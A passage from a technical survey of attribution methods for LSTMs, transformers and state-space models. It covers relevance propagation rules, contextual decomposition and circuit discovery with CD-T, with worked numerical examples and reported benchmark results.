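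$$R_{\text{in}} = \frac{\epsilon}{\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}(x)}\; R_{\text{out}}$$

With a variance of 1 and $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$, about a millionth of the total relevance is left. Individual scores can still be large, because positive and negative scores cancel in the sum. In a transformer that classified handwritten digits, the sum of the scores was almost anticorrelated with the output being explained.

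### Freezing the attention pattern and the denominator

The solution is to treat the attention pattern and the normalising denominator as constants during the backward pass. The head then becomes an ordinary weighted sum, and the epsilon rule (without its stabiliser) applies to each entry of the value vectors:

$$R(v_j) = \sum_t \frac{A_{tj}\,v_j}{\sum_{k} A_{tk}\,v_k}\; R(o_t)$$

Writing the two backward passes side by side shows that this is the same operation as signal-take-all in an LSTM. The LSTM column covers the direct path through the memory cell.

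| | LSTM memory | Attention head |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | $c_T = \sum_j \big(i_j \prod_{k>j} f_k\big)\, g_j$ | $o_t = \sum_j A_{tj}\, v_j$ |
| Frozen | $i_j$ and $f_k$ | $A_{tj}$ |
| Backward value of the signal | $\delta_{g_j} = \big(i_j \prod_{k>j} f_k\big)\,\delta_{c_T}$ | $\delta_{v_j} = \sum_t A_{tj}\,\delta_{o_t}$ |
| Relevance of the signal | $g_j\,\delta_{g_j}$ | $v_j\,\delta_{v_j}$ |
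| Relevance of the frozen factors | 0 | 0 |

Ali and colleagues call the attention pattern a gating term and cite the LSTM chapter by Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues as precedent and theoretical justification. In the two-token example, the source tokens receive relevance of 3 and −1 through their values, and the query and keys receive none.

Freezing the denominator makes normalisation linear as well. In RMSNorm, a common variant that does not subtract the mean, each entry keeps the relevance it received. Implementing the method requires one stop-gradient call at each of these places, followed by ordinary gradient × input.

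One test strongly supports freezing the normalisation denominator, which has no LSTM precedent, but gives only slight support to freezing the attention pattern, the rule inherited from LSTMs. The researchers began with an empty input, added words or graph nodes from the most to the least relevant, and measured the area under the curve of the correct class's probability. On film-review sentences, gradient × input scored 0.847. Freezing only the attention pattern raised this to 0.855, freezing only the denominator raised it to 0.907, and freezing both raised it to 0.908. Across all nine datasets, freezing both scored between 0.001 and 0.015 higher than freezing the denominator alone.

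### AttnLRP, which propagates through the softmax

A frozen attention pattern can show which values a head passed on, but not why the head attended to those tokens. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) therefore propagates relevance through the pattern to the queries and keys. The paper calls the frozen-pattern method CP-LRP, where CP stands for conservative propagation.

AttnLRP works back from the head's output in four steps:

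1. The epsilon rule divides the output's relevance among the products $A_{tj} v_j$.
2. Each product gives half of its relevance to the pattern weight and half to the value.
3. Relevance passes from the pattern weights to the attention scores by the softmax rule below.
4. Each score is itself a sum of products, of query entries with key entries, so the first two steps apply again.

The softmax rule is

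$$R(s_j) = s_j\Big(R(A_{tj}) - A_{tj}\sum_k R(A_{tk})\Big)$$

Achtibat and colleagues justify the half rule with Shapley values, which average a factor's effect over every order in which the factors could be introduced. With a baseline of zero, neither factor contributes anything without the other, so each is credited with half of the product.

The softmax rule is gradient × input applied to the softmax, and it does not conserve relevance. Achtibat and colleagues assign the difference to a bias term, which does not propagate it further back. They argue that a softmax over $N$ scores outputs $1/N$ even when every score is zero, so part of its output does not come from the scores.

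Earlier versions of LRP enforced conservation here, either by spreading the bias over the scores or by passing each weight's relevance directly to its own score. On a passage about Mount Everest, both approaches produced relevances as large as $10^{15}$ in LLaMA 2, while AttnLRP's stayed between −4 and 4. The relevances become so large because these rules can assign relevance to a score of zero, and the next step back then divides by that zero.

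Here is the example head again, with the relevance of its output set to 2:

| Recipient | Frozen pattern | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
| First source token, through its value | 3 | 1.50 |
| First source token, through its key | 0 | 0.60 |
| Second source token, through its value | −1 | −0.50 |
| Second source token, through its key | 0 | −0.19 |
| Receiving token, through its query | 0 | 0.41 |
| Softmax bias | 0 | 0.18 |
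| Sum | 2 | 2.00 |

AttnLRP first assigns relevance of 1.5 and −0.5 to the two attention weights, which sums to 1. It then assigns 1.6 × (1.5 − 0.75) = 1.2 to the first attention score and 0.5 × (−0.5 − 0.25) = −0.375 to the second, and splits each amount equally between the query and the corresponding key.

The example also shows a weakness in the rule, which multiplies by the scores themselves even though a softmax depends only on their differences. Adding 10 to both keys changes neither the pattern nor the output, but it raises the first token's total from 2.1 to 5.85 and lowers the second's from −0.69 to −4.44. The frozen rule gives the same result before and after.

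Researchers dispute whether the extra credit makes attributions more accurate. In image transformers, at least, it matters less than the choice of rule for ordinary weighted sums. The gamma rule, which gives extra weight to contributions with the same sign as the total, raised CP-LRP's score from 2.53 to 6.06 on a deletion test with ImageNet pictures. AttnLRP with the gamma rule scored 6.19. For language models, Achtibat and colleagues found the epsilon rule sufficient.

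### Activation functions and gated MLPs

Ali and colleagues kept the ordinary gradient everywhere else, including in the activation functions inside the MLP. Arras, Puri and colleagues point out that early transformer versions of LRP lacked a rule for these functions. The rule LRP already used for tanh fills this gap by giving the input of an activation function all the relevance of its output.

For the usual activation functions, this again means treating one factor as a constant. SiLU is $z\,\sigma(z)$, and GELU is $z\,\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. Holding $\sigma(z)$ or $\Phi(z)$ constant leaves a linear function of $z$. Without this step, gradient × input can differ considerably from the activation's output. At $z = 2$, SiLU outputs 1.76, but gradient × input gives 2.18. At $z = -2$, the output is −0.24, but gradient × input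 gives +0.18, which has the wrong sign.

In a gated MLP, write $u = W_{\text{gate}}\,x$ and $v = W_{\text{up}}\,x$ for the two branches, and $m_k = \mathrm{SiLU}(u_k)\,v_k$ for one entry of the product. The half rule prevents the double counting of gradient × input, and together with the epsilon rule it gives

$$R(x_i) = \sum_k \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W^{\text{gate}}_{ki}\,x_i}{u_k} + \frac{W^{\text{up}}_{ki}\,x_i}{v_k}\right) R(m_k)$$

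A programmer can get the same result by replacing the product with half of itself plus a frozen copy of the other half.

Halving relevance between the two branches of a gated MLP does less damage than halving it in an LSTM, because both branches read the same vector at the same position and the halves are added back together there. The rule can change which entries of that vector get credit, and therefore which words do, but it does not reduce the total relevance passed back to distant tokens.

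Once relevance can pass through the MLP, every neuron in it gets a relevance score. Achtibat and colleagues gave the small language model Phi-1.5 a prompt about where ice bears live, and the model completed it with "Arctic". One of the neurons with high relevance responds to text about cold. When they switched this neuron off and amplified another that responds to sweets, the model wrote that the bears live in a candy store.

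### Mamba, a gated recurrence without attention

State-space models return to the LSTM's approach of carrying a memory forward through the text. *Mamba* (2023) added a selection mechanism, which lets the current input determine what the memory keeps. In the notation of Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024), in *MambaLRP*, the recurrence is

$$h_t = \bar A_t\, h_{t-1} + \bar B_t\, x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t\, h_t$$

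$\bar A_t$, $\bar B_t$ and $C_t$ all depend on $x_t$ and act much like the forget, input and output gates of an LSTM. The surrounding block then multiplies $y_t$ by one more gate, a SiLU applied to a linear function of the block's input.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues repeated the layer-by-layer check and found that gradient × input breaks conservation in three places. They froze terms in two of these places and halved the gradient in the third. To test each correction, they masked the words of film-review sentences in order of relevance, once starting with the least relevant and once with the most relevant, and measured the area between the two resulting curves of the model's output.

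| Component | Why conservation fails | Correction | Score without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiLU | The slope differs from the ratio of output to input | Freeze $\sigma(z)$ | 1.943 |
| Recurrence | $\bar A_t$, $\bar B_t$ and $C_t$ depend on the input | Freeze all three | 0.577 |
| Outer gate | Each factor gets the whole product | Half rule | 1.721 |

With all three corrections, the score was 1.978. Most of the improvement comes from freezing the recurrence, which makes the output an exact weighted sum of the inputs:

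$$y_T = \sum_{j} C_T \Big(\prod_{k=j+1}^{T} \bar A_k\Big) \bar B_j\, x_j$$

Each input is credited with its own term. The LSTM has a second route to earlier words, which is absent here because $x_t$ does not depend on the previous state within the same layer.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared the half rule at the outer gate with freezing the gate, which is signal-take-all. The frozen gate scored 1.577, worse than both the half rule and leaving the double counting uncorrected. The ordering was the same in a vision model, with 4.715 for the half rule, 4.022 for no correction and 3.592 for the frozen gate. In this test, giving the gate some credit mattered more than getting the total right. They did not try crediting only the gate, since long-range information travels through the other branch.

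MambaLRP thus assigns no relevance to the gates inside the recurrence and half to the gate outside it. A practical argument for this combination, which Rezaei Jafari and colleagues do not make, is that halving at every step of the recurrence would make early tokens' relevance fade, as it did in the LSTM.

They also used the method to check whether a model retrieves facts for the right reason. In one test, a long text contained a passkey, 6300, and a decoy sentence about room 6300. The model produced the correct digits, which an accuracy score would have counted as a success, but the method attributed them to the room number.

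### Positions, experts and newer recurrences

Transformers also use positional encodings to represent the order of tokens, but most propagation rules ignore them. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, show that ignoring them breaks conservation and loses the relevance due to position. They redefine the input as pairs of a token and a position, and derive rules for learned, absolute and rotary encodings. Rotary encodings rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so they affect the output only through the attention pattern. Rules that treat this pattern as constant therefore assign them no relevance.

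Mixture-of-experts models add another product. A router scores several MLPs, called experts, keeps the few with the highest scores, and multiplies each one's output by a softmax weight. AttnLRP applies its half rule here, splitting the relevance equally between the expert's output and the router's weight, and propagates the router's half back through the softmax. Achtibat and colleagues tested this on Mixtral 8x7b by counting how often the most relevant token in a passage was inside the correct answer. It was in 50% of cases when every gate-like factor was frozen. This rose to 70% with AttnLRP's rules in the attention layers, to 78% with the half rule in the gated MLPs, and to 96% with the routing rule.

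The last step is large, but the comparison needs two qualifications. The frozen version is an extension by Achtibat and colleagues, because Ali and colleagues had not proposed a rule for routers. The test also assumes that the model used the words of the answer and little else. The rule itself explains only the weights of the chosen experts, so an expert that narrowly missed selection gets no relevance, even if it would have changed the output.

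*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) avoids these rules by treating a whole expert as one unit. It uses direct logit attribution, which measures how much a component's output directly raises the score of a particular next word. This credits the expert without tracing anything back through the router.

Among the newer recurrences, gated linear attention is the easiest to fit into the existing scheme. As *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (2026) describes it, the model keeps a matrix as its memory. At each step it scales the rows of that matrix by sigmoid gates computed from the current input, adds the product of a key and a value, and reads out the result with a query. Unrolled over all earlier steps, the output is

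$$o_T = \sum_{j} \Big(q_T^\top \Big[\prod_{m=j+1}^{T} G_m\Big] k_j\Big)\, v_j$$

where $G_m$ is the diagonal matrix of gates at step $m$. If one freezes the gates, the keys and the queries, this is again a weighted sum of values. DeltaNet, a related model, first removes whatever its memory holds under the current key and then writes the new value. Freezing works there too, but the token that triggers the removal gets no credit for what it erased, like a word that closes a forget gate in an LSTM.

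*On Subquadratic Architectures* (2026) finds very similar gating across this family. Mamba-2 ties its input and forget gates together, while Gated DeltaNet and xLSTM, a recent extension of the LSTM, keep them separate. One version of xLSTM also feeds its previous state back through recurrent weights, so a relevance rule for it would also have to follow the LSTM's second route. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues expect their rules to carry over to other models with multiplicative gates, but tested only Mamba and a vision model based on it. No one seems to have designed relevance rules specifically for DeltaNet or xLSTM yet.

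### The rules now in use

Current methods handle normalisation, activation functions and gated MLPs in largely the same way, but differ on attention. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025), which uses LRP to estimate the effects of interventions, freezes the attention pattern and applies the half rule to gates.

| Component | Ali and colleagues | AttnLRP | MambaLRP | RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
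| Attention pattern | Frozen | Half rule, then softmax rule | – | Frozen |
| State-space parameters | – | – | Frozen | – |
| Normalising denominator | Frozen | Frozen | Frozen | Frozen |
| GELU or SiLU | Ordinary gradient | Input gets everything | Input gets everything | Input gets everything |
| Multiplicative gate | – | Half rule | Half rule | Half rule |

AttnLRP has a maintained software library, LXT, and recent studies use the method as a ready-made tool. *CRANE* (2026) scores neurons with it to find those that matter for a particular language, and *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies it to forecasting models as gradient × input with a modified backward pass. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) attaches LRP rules to individual operations in the computation graph that deep-learning software already records, so a new architecture does not need its own LRP implementation.

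## Contextual decomposition, from LSTM phrases to transformer circuits

Murdoch and colleagues, who introduced contextual decomposition (CD), argue that an LSTM uses its gates to model interactions between words, whereas relevance propagation usually treats a gate as only controlling the flow of information. In the phrase "used to be my favorite", the first three words reverse the effect of the last two, and an LSTM can represent this by using "used to be" to set a gate that multiplies the content of "favorite". CD therefore scores phrases as well as single words. The user picks any run of consecutive words, and CD computes what that run contributed by itself.

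### Splitting every state into two parts

For the chosen phrase, CD runs the network forward and splits both the output and the memory at every step:

$$h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t, \qquad c_t = \beta^c_t + \gamma^c_t$$

The $\beta$ part comes solely from the phrase. The $\gamma$ part is everything else, including interactions between the phrase and the other words. Both start at zero. After the last word, the classifier multiplies $h_T$ by a weight matrix $W$, so $W\beta_T$ is the phrase's score and can be interpreted like a coefficient in a logistic regression.

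To carry the decomposition from one step to the next, CD needs a way to split both nonlinear functions and products.

**Nonlinear functions.** A gate is the sigmoid of a sum, and the terms of that sum come from the phrase, the other words and a bias. One could add the terms one at a time and credit each with the change it causes, but the credit would depend on the order. Murdoch and colleagues average over all orders, which is cheap because there are never more than four terms. With two terms, the first gets

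$$L(y_1) = \tfrac12\big[\tanh(y_1) - \tanh(0)\big] + \tfrac12\big[\tanh(y_1 + y_2) - \tanh(y_2)\big]$$

The output of $\tanh(2 - 1)$ is 0.76, and each input's part is its average effect over the two orders in which the inputs can be added. Adding the 2 first raises the output from 0 to 0.96, and adding it second raises the output from −0.76 to 0.76, a change of 1.52, so its part is 1.24. The −1 changes the output by −0.76 if added first and by −0.20 if added second, so its part is −0.48.

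The two parts sum to 0.76, as they should, but one of them is 1.24, which tanh can never output. The parts are contributions to the total, not activations that the network could have with one of the terms missing. When the terms have opposite signs, the parts can also be much larger than their sum.

This average is the Shapley value, which Achtibat and colleagues later used to justify the half rule. Murdoch and colleagues depart from it only when one of the terms is a bias. They then average only over the orders in which the bias comes first, because this improved their results.

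**Products.** Once each factor is a sum, CD multiplies the sums out. Suppose again that a forget gate of 0.8 multiplies a memory value of 5. Of the gate's 0.8, let 0.5 come from the bias, 0.1 from the phrase and 0.2 from other words. Of the memory's 5, let 3 come from the phrase and 2 from other words. The product of 4 then has six cross-terms:

| | Memory from the phrase (3) | Memory from other words (2) |
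|---|---|---|
| Gate from the bias (0.5) | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Gate from the phrase (0.1) | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Gate from other words (0.2) | 0.6 | 0.4 |

CD assigns 1.5 and 0.3 to the phrase, a total of 1.8, and the other 2.2 to $\gamma$. The 2.2 includes the 0.6 and the 0.2, which depend on both the phrase and its context, because CD assigns such joint terms entirely to the remainder instead of splitting them. CD treats the product of the input gate and the new content the same way, except that the new content has its own bias. It assigns the product of a phrase term and a bias term to the phrase, and the product of the two biases to $\gamma$.

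Under this strict standard, a phrase gets no credit for closing a gate on content from other words, and it loses credit for its own content to the extent that other words kept the gate open.

Unlike the other gates, the output gate is not split. Murdoch and colleagues set $\beta_t = o_t \odot L(\beta^c_t)$ because splitting it did not improve their results. CD therefore follows the signal-take-all rule at this gate, even though the method is based on the idea that gates carry interactions.

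Contextual decomposition needs a separate forward pass for each phrase. Arras, Osman and colleagues point out that scoring every word in a sentence therefore takes one forward pass per word, while relevance propagation needs only one forward and one backward pass.

### The evidence from sentiment analysis

Murdoch and colleagues trained LSTMs to classify film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) and reviews from Yelp. They checked the scores of single words by correlating them with the coefficients of a logistic regression that ignores word order. On SST, the regression's accuracy was 83.2% and the LSTM's was 87.2%.

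| Method | SST, word correlation | Yelp, word correlation | SST, phrase separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.375 | 0.336 | 0.61 |
| Leave one out | 0.510 | 0.358 | 0.58 |
| Cell decomposition | 0.490 | 0.560 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.724 | 0.471 | 0.33 |
| Contextual decomposition | 0.758 | 0.520 | 0.74 |

For single words, CD did slightly better than integrated gradients on SST. On Yelp, it came second to cell decomposition, which Murdoch and Szlam proposed in 2017.

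The last column shows how well each method's scores separated positive phrases from negative ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. SST labels the sentiment of phrases as well as whole reviews, so Murdoch and colleagues could use phrases that make up between a third and two thirds of a review and have the opposite label to it. Integrated gradients scored 87% of the positive phrases as negative. Cell decomposition gave negative phrases higher scores than positive ones.

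Arras, Osman and colleagues object to both tests. The logistic regression is a bag-of-words model, so it cannot take word order and context into account, while an LSTM can. A good explanation of the LSTM should therefore differ from the regression wherever the LSTM uses context. It should also differ from the phrase labels there, because annotators assigned them without regard to the rest of the sentence. If a network treats "my favorite" as evidence against a restaurant because "used to be" comes before it, a negative score for "my favorite" is not obviously wrong.

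The two tests also rank the rivals quite differently. Gradient × input did worst on words and second best on phrases, and integrated gradients did well on the words of SST and badly on its phrases. The phrase test does suit the purpose of CD, which is to measure what a phrase contributes by itself, but it shows little about whether the scores describe the network correctly. (On a toy task with a known answer, subtracting one number from another, CD was unreliable.)

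The negation scores, which isolate what a phrase like "not good" adds beyond its parts, are closer to what CD was designed for. Of the other methods that Murdoch and colleagues tested, only leave-one-out can produce such a score, and its scores for positive and negative negations overlapped around zero. The CD scores lay at the outer edges of the distribution of all interactions. Murdoch and colleagues present this comparison only as a plot, without a summary statistic.

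CD also gives each phrase or interaction a vector, $\beta_T$. The nearest neighbours of "not bad" included "never dull" and "n't drag", so the network appears to represent negated criticism as a distinct category.

### Which interactions belong to the phrase

*Analysing Neural Language Models* (Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes, 2019) introduced generalised contextual decomposition (GCD), which lets researchers vary how they assign cross-terms. Multiplying the forget gate's three parts by the memory's two gives six cross-terms, and multiplying the input gate's three parts by the new content's three gives nine more. The original contextual decomposition assigns five of these 15 to the phrase.

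| | Memory: phrase | Memory: other words | New content: phrase | New content: other words | New content: bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate: phrase | Original | – | Original | – | Original |
| Gate: bias | Original | – | Original | – | Added, if the current word is in the phrase |
| Gate: other words | Added | – | Added | – | – |

The two additions in the bottom row are signals from inside the phrase that pass through a gate opened by words outside it. Jumelet and colleagues took this idea from work by Arras, Montavon and colleagues on relevance propagation. They adopted it to handle sentences like "The boys near the car greet", where the verb's form depends only on "boys" but the words in between determine when the network needs that information. If those words open the gate, the original method leaves the subject's contribution out of its score.

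The two extra terms bring GCD close to signal-take-all, the rule that gives gates no credit, even though contextual decomposition began by treating gates as the carriers of interactions. In the example above, GCD adds the 0.6 to the phrase's 1.8, which makes 2.4. This is exactly 0.8 × 3, the whole gate times the phrase's part of the memory, so GCD divides the product at the forget gate as signal-take-all would. At the input gate, GCD differs from signal-take-all only in the terms that involve the bias of the new content.

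Jumelet and colleagues also objected to putting the bias first. A bias in that position gets the same contribution however large the other terms are, and that contribution tends to be too large. They used all orders of the terms instead.

They applied GCD to a two-layer LSTM language model trained on Wikipedia. To find out what made the model choose a singular or plural verb, they kept only the part of its prediction due to the subject, or only the part due to the LSTM's bias terms, and checked which verb form that part favoured.

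| Sentence type | Full model correct | Subject alone | Biases alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, singular subject | 100% | 73.3% | 97.3% |
| Simple, plural subject | 100% | 100% | 32.7% |
| Singular subject, then a plural noun | 87.2% | 90.3% | 98.8% |
| Plural subject, then a singular noun | 92.0% | 100% | 0.0% |

The biases alone nearly always favour the singular. Jumelet and colleagues conclude that the singular is the model's default, and that it predicts a plural verb only when a plural subject provides evidence for one. Frequency does not explain this, because the plural forms of the tested verbs were over five times as common in the training text.

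The results for gender were similar. In sentences such as "The monk liked the nun, because", the biases favoured "he" in 85% to 98% of cases, even without the bias of the output layer. When both people were unambiguously female, the full model still favoured "she" in almost 99% of cases. When both had job titles that are only stereotypically female, it favoured "he" in 84.6% of cases. The default was again the more common word, with "he" appearing nearly four times as often as "she".

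The size of the effect depends on which orderings are counted. In simple singular sentences, when every interaction with a bias was removed, the correct verb still scored higher in only 7.7% of cases if the bias came first in each ordering, but in 69.7% if all orderings counted. So the singular depends much less on the biases than the original ordering suggested. Jumelet and colleagues calculated these numbers by discarding terms from a decomposition of one ordinary run. They did not delete the biases from the network and run it again, though they describe a causal relation between plural subjects and plural verbs. The singular default held either way, and a second language model gave similar results.

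### Hierarchies of phrases, and whether context should matter

Even a short sentence contains many phrases, and CD does not indicate which ones are worth looking at. *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions* (Singh, Murdoch and Yu, 2018) added a search method called agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD). ACD scores every word, then builds a tree by extending the most promising groups one neighbouring word at a time, giving priority to the extensions that change the score most. For "not very good", it first joins "very" and "good" into a strongly positive phrase, then adds "not", which makes the whole phrase negative.

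They also extended CD to image classifiers, where the original rules did badly on deep networks. They made two changes. The phrase's part now passes through an activation function alone, and the remainder is whatever is left over. For $\tanh(2 - 1)$, this gives $\tanh(2) = 0.96$ and −0.20 instead of 1.24 and −0.48. In a layer with weights $W$ and a bias $b$, the two parts share the bias in proportion to their size:

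$$\beta' = W\beta + \frac{|W\beta|}{|W\beta| + |W\gamma|}\; b$$

The trees helped to locate errors. One LSTM correctly scored "a great ensemble cast" as positive and the rest of the sentence, about a film that stays ordinary, as negative. It went wrong only when it combined the two phrases and scored the whole sentence as positive. The trees also showed that an image classifier recognised a hockey puck partly by the player's skates.

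Singh and colleagues asked eleven graduate students, all of whom had taken a machine learning class, to judge which was more accurate, a normal model or a copy with some of its weights shuffled. On film reviews, only ACD and plain CD helped the students do better than chance. The difference between the two methods was not significant, so the study does not show that ACD's tree helped. On photographs, only ACD helped the students do better than chance, but its lead over the other methods was not significant (p-values between 0.07 and 0.15).

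Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, found a more basic problem. Measuring the effect of combining two phrases requires a score for each phrase on its own, and that score should not depend on the rest of the sentence. Neither CD nor ACD meets this condition. CD's original rule gives a term of 2 inside a tanh a score of 1.24 if the context contributes −1, but 0.60 if the context contributes +1. ACD avoids this at the activation function, but its formula for the bias contains $\gamma$, so the context affects the score there.

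Their solution is to average over contexts. A language model generates alternative neighbouring words, and the phrase's part becomes its average effect across them:

$$\beta' = \mathbb{E}_{\gamma}\big[\sigma(\beta + \gamma) - \sigma(\gamma)\big]$$

They call this sampling and contextual decomposition (SCD). It treats products the same way, so the phrase gets every cross-term that involves it, whereas the original method gave joint terms to the remainder. A simpler variant, sampling and occlusion (SOC), masks the phrase in each sampled context and averages the change in the output, without any decomposition.

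Jin and colleagues used SST to compare these methods on an LSTM and on BERT, a transformer. They correlated word scores with a linear model's coefficients, and phrase scores with human ratings.

| Method | LSTM, words | LSTM, phrases | BERT, words | BERT, phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CD | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| ACD | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Phrase given to the model alone | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
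| SCD | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| SOC | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

The objection to a bag-of-words standard applies even more strongly here. Linear coefficients and ratings of isolated phrases do not depend on context, so they favour a method built to ignore it. The comparison still counts against CD. On the LSTM, feeding the network the phrase alone agreed with the human ratings better than either older decomposition did, and almost as well as the new ones. On BERT, the older decompositions did much worse than the sampling methods, and the best scores came from SOC, which uses only the network's inputs and outputs. The sampling seems to help more than the decomposition.

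### From phrases to attention heads

*Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) introduces CD-T, a method that uses decomposition to find circuits. A circuit is a small part of a network that accounts for its behaviour on one task. Until then, researchers had mostly found circuits by replacing activations and measuring the result. Bin Yu co-authored this paper as well as the original CD and ACD papers.

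In CD-T, $\beta$ can be any part of any activation, not just a phrase. To score an attention head, Hsu and colleagues set $\gamma$ to the head's average output over a set of altered prompts and $\beta$ to the head's deviation from that average on the actual prompt. They then follow both parts through the later layers. Because the average serves as the baseline, a head that outputs the same thing on every prompt gets no credit.

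Most layers use the rules from ACD. For attention, Jin and colleagues had left the softmax undivided when they applied SCD to BERT. Hsu and colleagues divide it. Let $\beta_q$, $\beta_k$ and $\beta_v$ be the relevant parts of the queries, keys and values. Then

$$\beta_s = \frac{\beta_q^\top \beta_k}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \beta_A = \mathrm{softmax}(\beta_s), \qquad \beta_{\text{out}} = \beta_A\,\beta_v$$

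At each stage, $\beta$ includes only products of relevant parts: the relevant part of the query times that of the key, and then the relevant part of the attention pattern times that of the value. Murdoch and colleagues chose the same rule for LSTM gates. $\gamma$ is the actual value minus $\beta$.

Because of the softmax, this policy can assign credit that doesn't reflect the head's actual attention. The head in the earlier example attends to two tokens with weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and their values are 4 and −4. If the source being scored supplied 3 of the first token's value of 4 and had no effect on the query, freezing the attention pattern would give it a credit of 0.75 × 3 = 2.25. In CD-T the relevant query is zero, so both relevant scores are zero. The softmax turns them into weights of 0.5 each, and the source gets 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. With twenty tokens, each would get a weight of 0.05,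 however sharply the real head attended to one of them. The ranking of sources may still hold, since the scores of competing sources can shrink by similar amounts, but the scores are hard to interpret as shares of the total.

The opposite problem arises when a source affects only which positions a head attends to. The source contributes to the query but not to the keys at earlier positions, so its part of the attention scores for those positions is zero.

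The search for a circuit runs backwards from the output:

1. For every head, propagate $\beta$ and $\gamma$ forward to the current target, which at first is the model's output.
2. Rank the heads by relevance. At the output, this is the task's own measure applied to $\beta$. At an internal target $t$, it is the ratio of sizes $\lVert\beta_t\rVert_1 / \lVert\gamma_t\rVert_1$.
3. Add the highest-ranked heads to the circuit and remove any that turn out not to help.
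4. Make the new heads the next targets and repeat, until the circuit performs about as well as the full model or stops improving.

Each decomposition takes about as much computation as one run of the model. The full search took seconds, while a leading method based on replacing activations often took hours. The search also recovered circuits that people had found by hand at least as well as that method did.

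The best-studied of these circuits is in GPT-2 small. Given "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to", the model has to predict "Mary". Wang and colleagues traced the relevant heads by hand in 2023. CD-T's first pass found the heads that copy the missing name to the output, the heads that work against them, and several backup heads. The next pass found the heads that stop the model from copying the repeated name, although some others looked equally relevant. Further back in the circuit, CD-T missed one head from the manual analysis and found another in its place. Hsu and colleagues used the manual analysis to decide which positions to examine, so this walkthrough does not test the automatic search.

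The heads that prevent the copying also show the difficulty with queries. According to Wang and colleagues, they work by changing the queries of the copying heads. But the published equations can credit them inside a copying head only through that head's attention to its own position. Although CD-T found the right heads here, it may have scored them by a different route from the one the model uses.

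Hsu and colleagues describe their equations as free of approximation. $\beta$ and $\gamma$ do always sum to the actual activation, but this does not guarantee that the division between them is correct. The division can also become unstable over many layers when the two parts have opposite signs, as they did when $\tanh(2 - 1)$ produced a part of 1.24. When the signs differ, Hsu and colleagues set one part to zero and give the whole sum to the other. They also rescale the scores layer by layer and choose by hand how many heads to keep in each round. Their circuits contain only attention heads, although the method could in principle include MLPs.

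### Later uses

The ratio in the second step measures size and ignores sign, so a head that works against the correct answer ranks as high as one that supports it. This helped identify the opposing heads in GPT-2, but it is a drawback when only the supporting heads are of interest. The method also depends on altered prompts, such as the same sentence with random names, and there is rarely an obvious equivalent for ordinary text.

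Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*, changed both. They take the average over natural examples, with equal numbers from each class. To score a head, they project $\beta$ onto the direction that raises the correct label relative to the others, so a head that lowers it gets a negative score. They searched Meta's language model Llama-3.2-1B for the heads that classify the sentiment of Indonesian text, and found a circuit of about 63 of the 512 heads. Replacing these heads' outputs with their averages cut accuracy by 53%, while doing the same to an equal number of random heads outside this circuit cut it by 14%.

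They then used the circuit to decide which parts of the model to train. They adapted the model to four related languages with little labelled data, including Javanese and Acehnese, by updating only the circuit's heads and the normalisation layers. This preserved the model's Indonesian ability most consistently. Training heads outside the circuit sometimes gave equal accuracy in the new languages, so that accuracy is weaker evidence for the circuit.

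The first version of CD-T, *Mechanistic Interpretation through Contextual Decomposition in Transformers* (2024), included a task of classifying pathology reports. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) reviews CD-T's application to a BERT model that reads such reports and predicts the Gleason score, a grade used in the prognosis of prostate cancer. CD-T selected a stable set of attention heads, and the words that received the most attention from those heads were treated as influential. Urologists found that these words matched diagnostic criteria, though the review questions how rigorous their assessment was. CD-T selected only the heads, and the words came from attention patterns, which show which words a head attends to but not what those words contributed to the predicted grade.

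## Gradients, integrated gradients and influence paths in LSTMs

Relevance propagation and contextual decomposition both need a rule for dividing a product. Sundararajan and colleagues take the view that a network is a function, and calculus already has a rule for products. If $p = q\,s$ for a gate $q$ and a signal $s$, a small change in the two changes the product by

$$dp = s\,dq + q\,ds$$

The first term is the effect through the gate and the second is the effect through the signal. The gradient for a word sums both effects, however many gates lie between the word and the output. On this view, a rule that gives the gate none of the credit, or exactly half, is arbitrary.

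### Saliency and gradient × input

The simplest method uses the gradient itself. Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, approximate the score of a class $c$ as a linear function of a word's embedding $e$:

$$S_c(e) \approx w^\top e + b, \qquad w = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial e}$$

A word's saliency is the entrywise absolute value of $w$. It measures how sensitive the score is to the word, but not whether the word counts for or against the class. Gradient × input keeps the term $w^\top e$, which has a sign.

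Li and colleagues trained a plain recurrent network, an LSTM and a bidirectional LSTM on film reviews. In "I hate the movie", all three had high saliency on "hate", and saliency was more sharply concentrated in the two LSTMs. The plain network's saliency map for "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting" was misleading. Only the second clause stood out, but the network rated the whole sentence very negative and the second clause alone positive, so it must have relied on the first clause. Li and colleagues suggest that a first derivative may be too rough an approximation of a highly nonlinear function.

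### Integrated gradients and its two axioms

Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the line from a baseline $x'$ to the input $x$. A program approximates this average by computing the gradient at evenly spaced points on the line, ending at $x$.

Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Before the approximation, the attributions add up to the integral of the output's rate of change along the line, which is the total change in the output:

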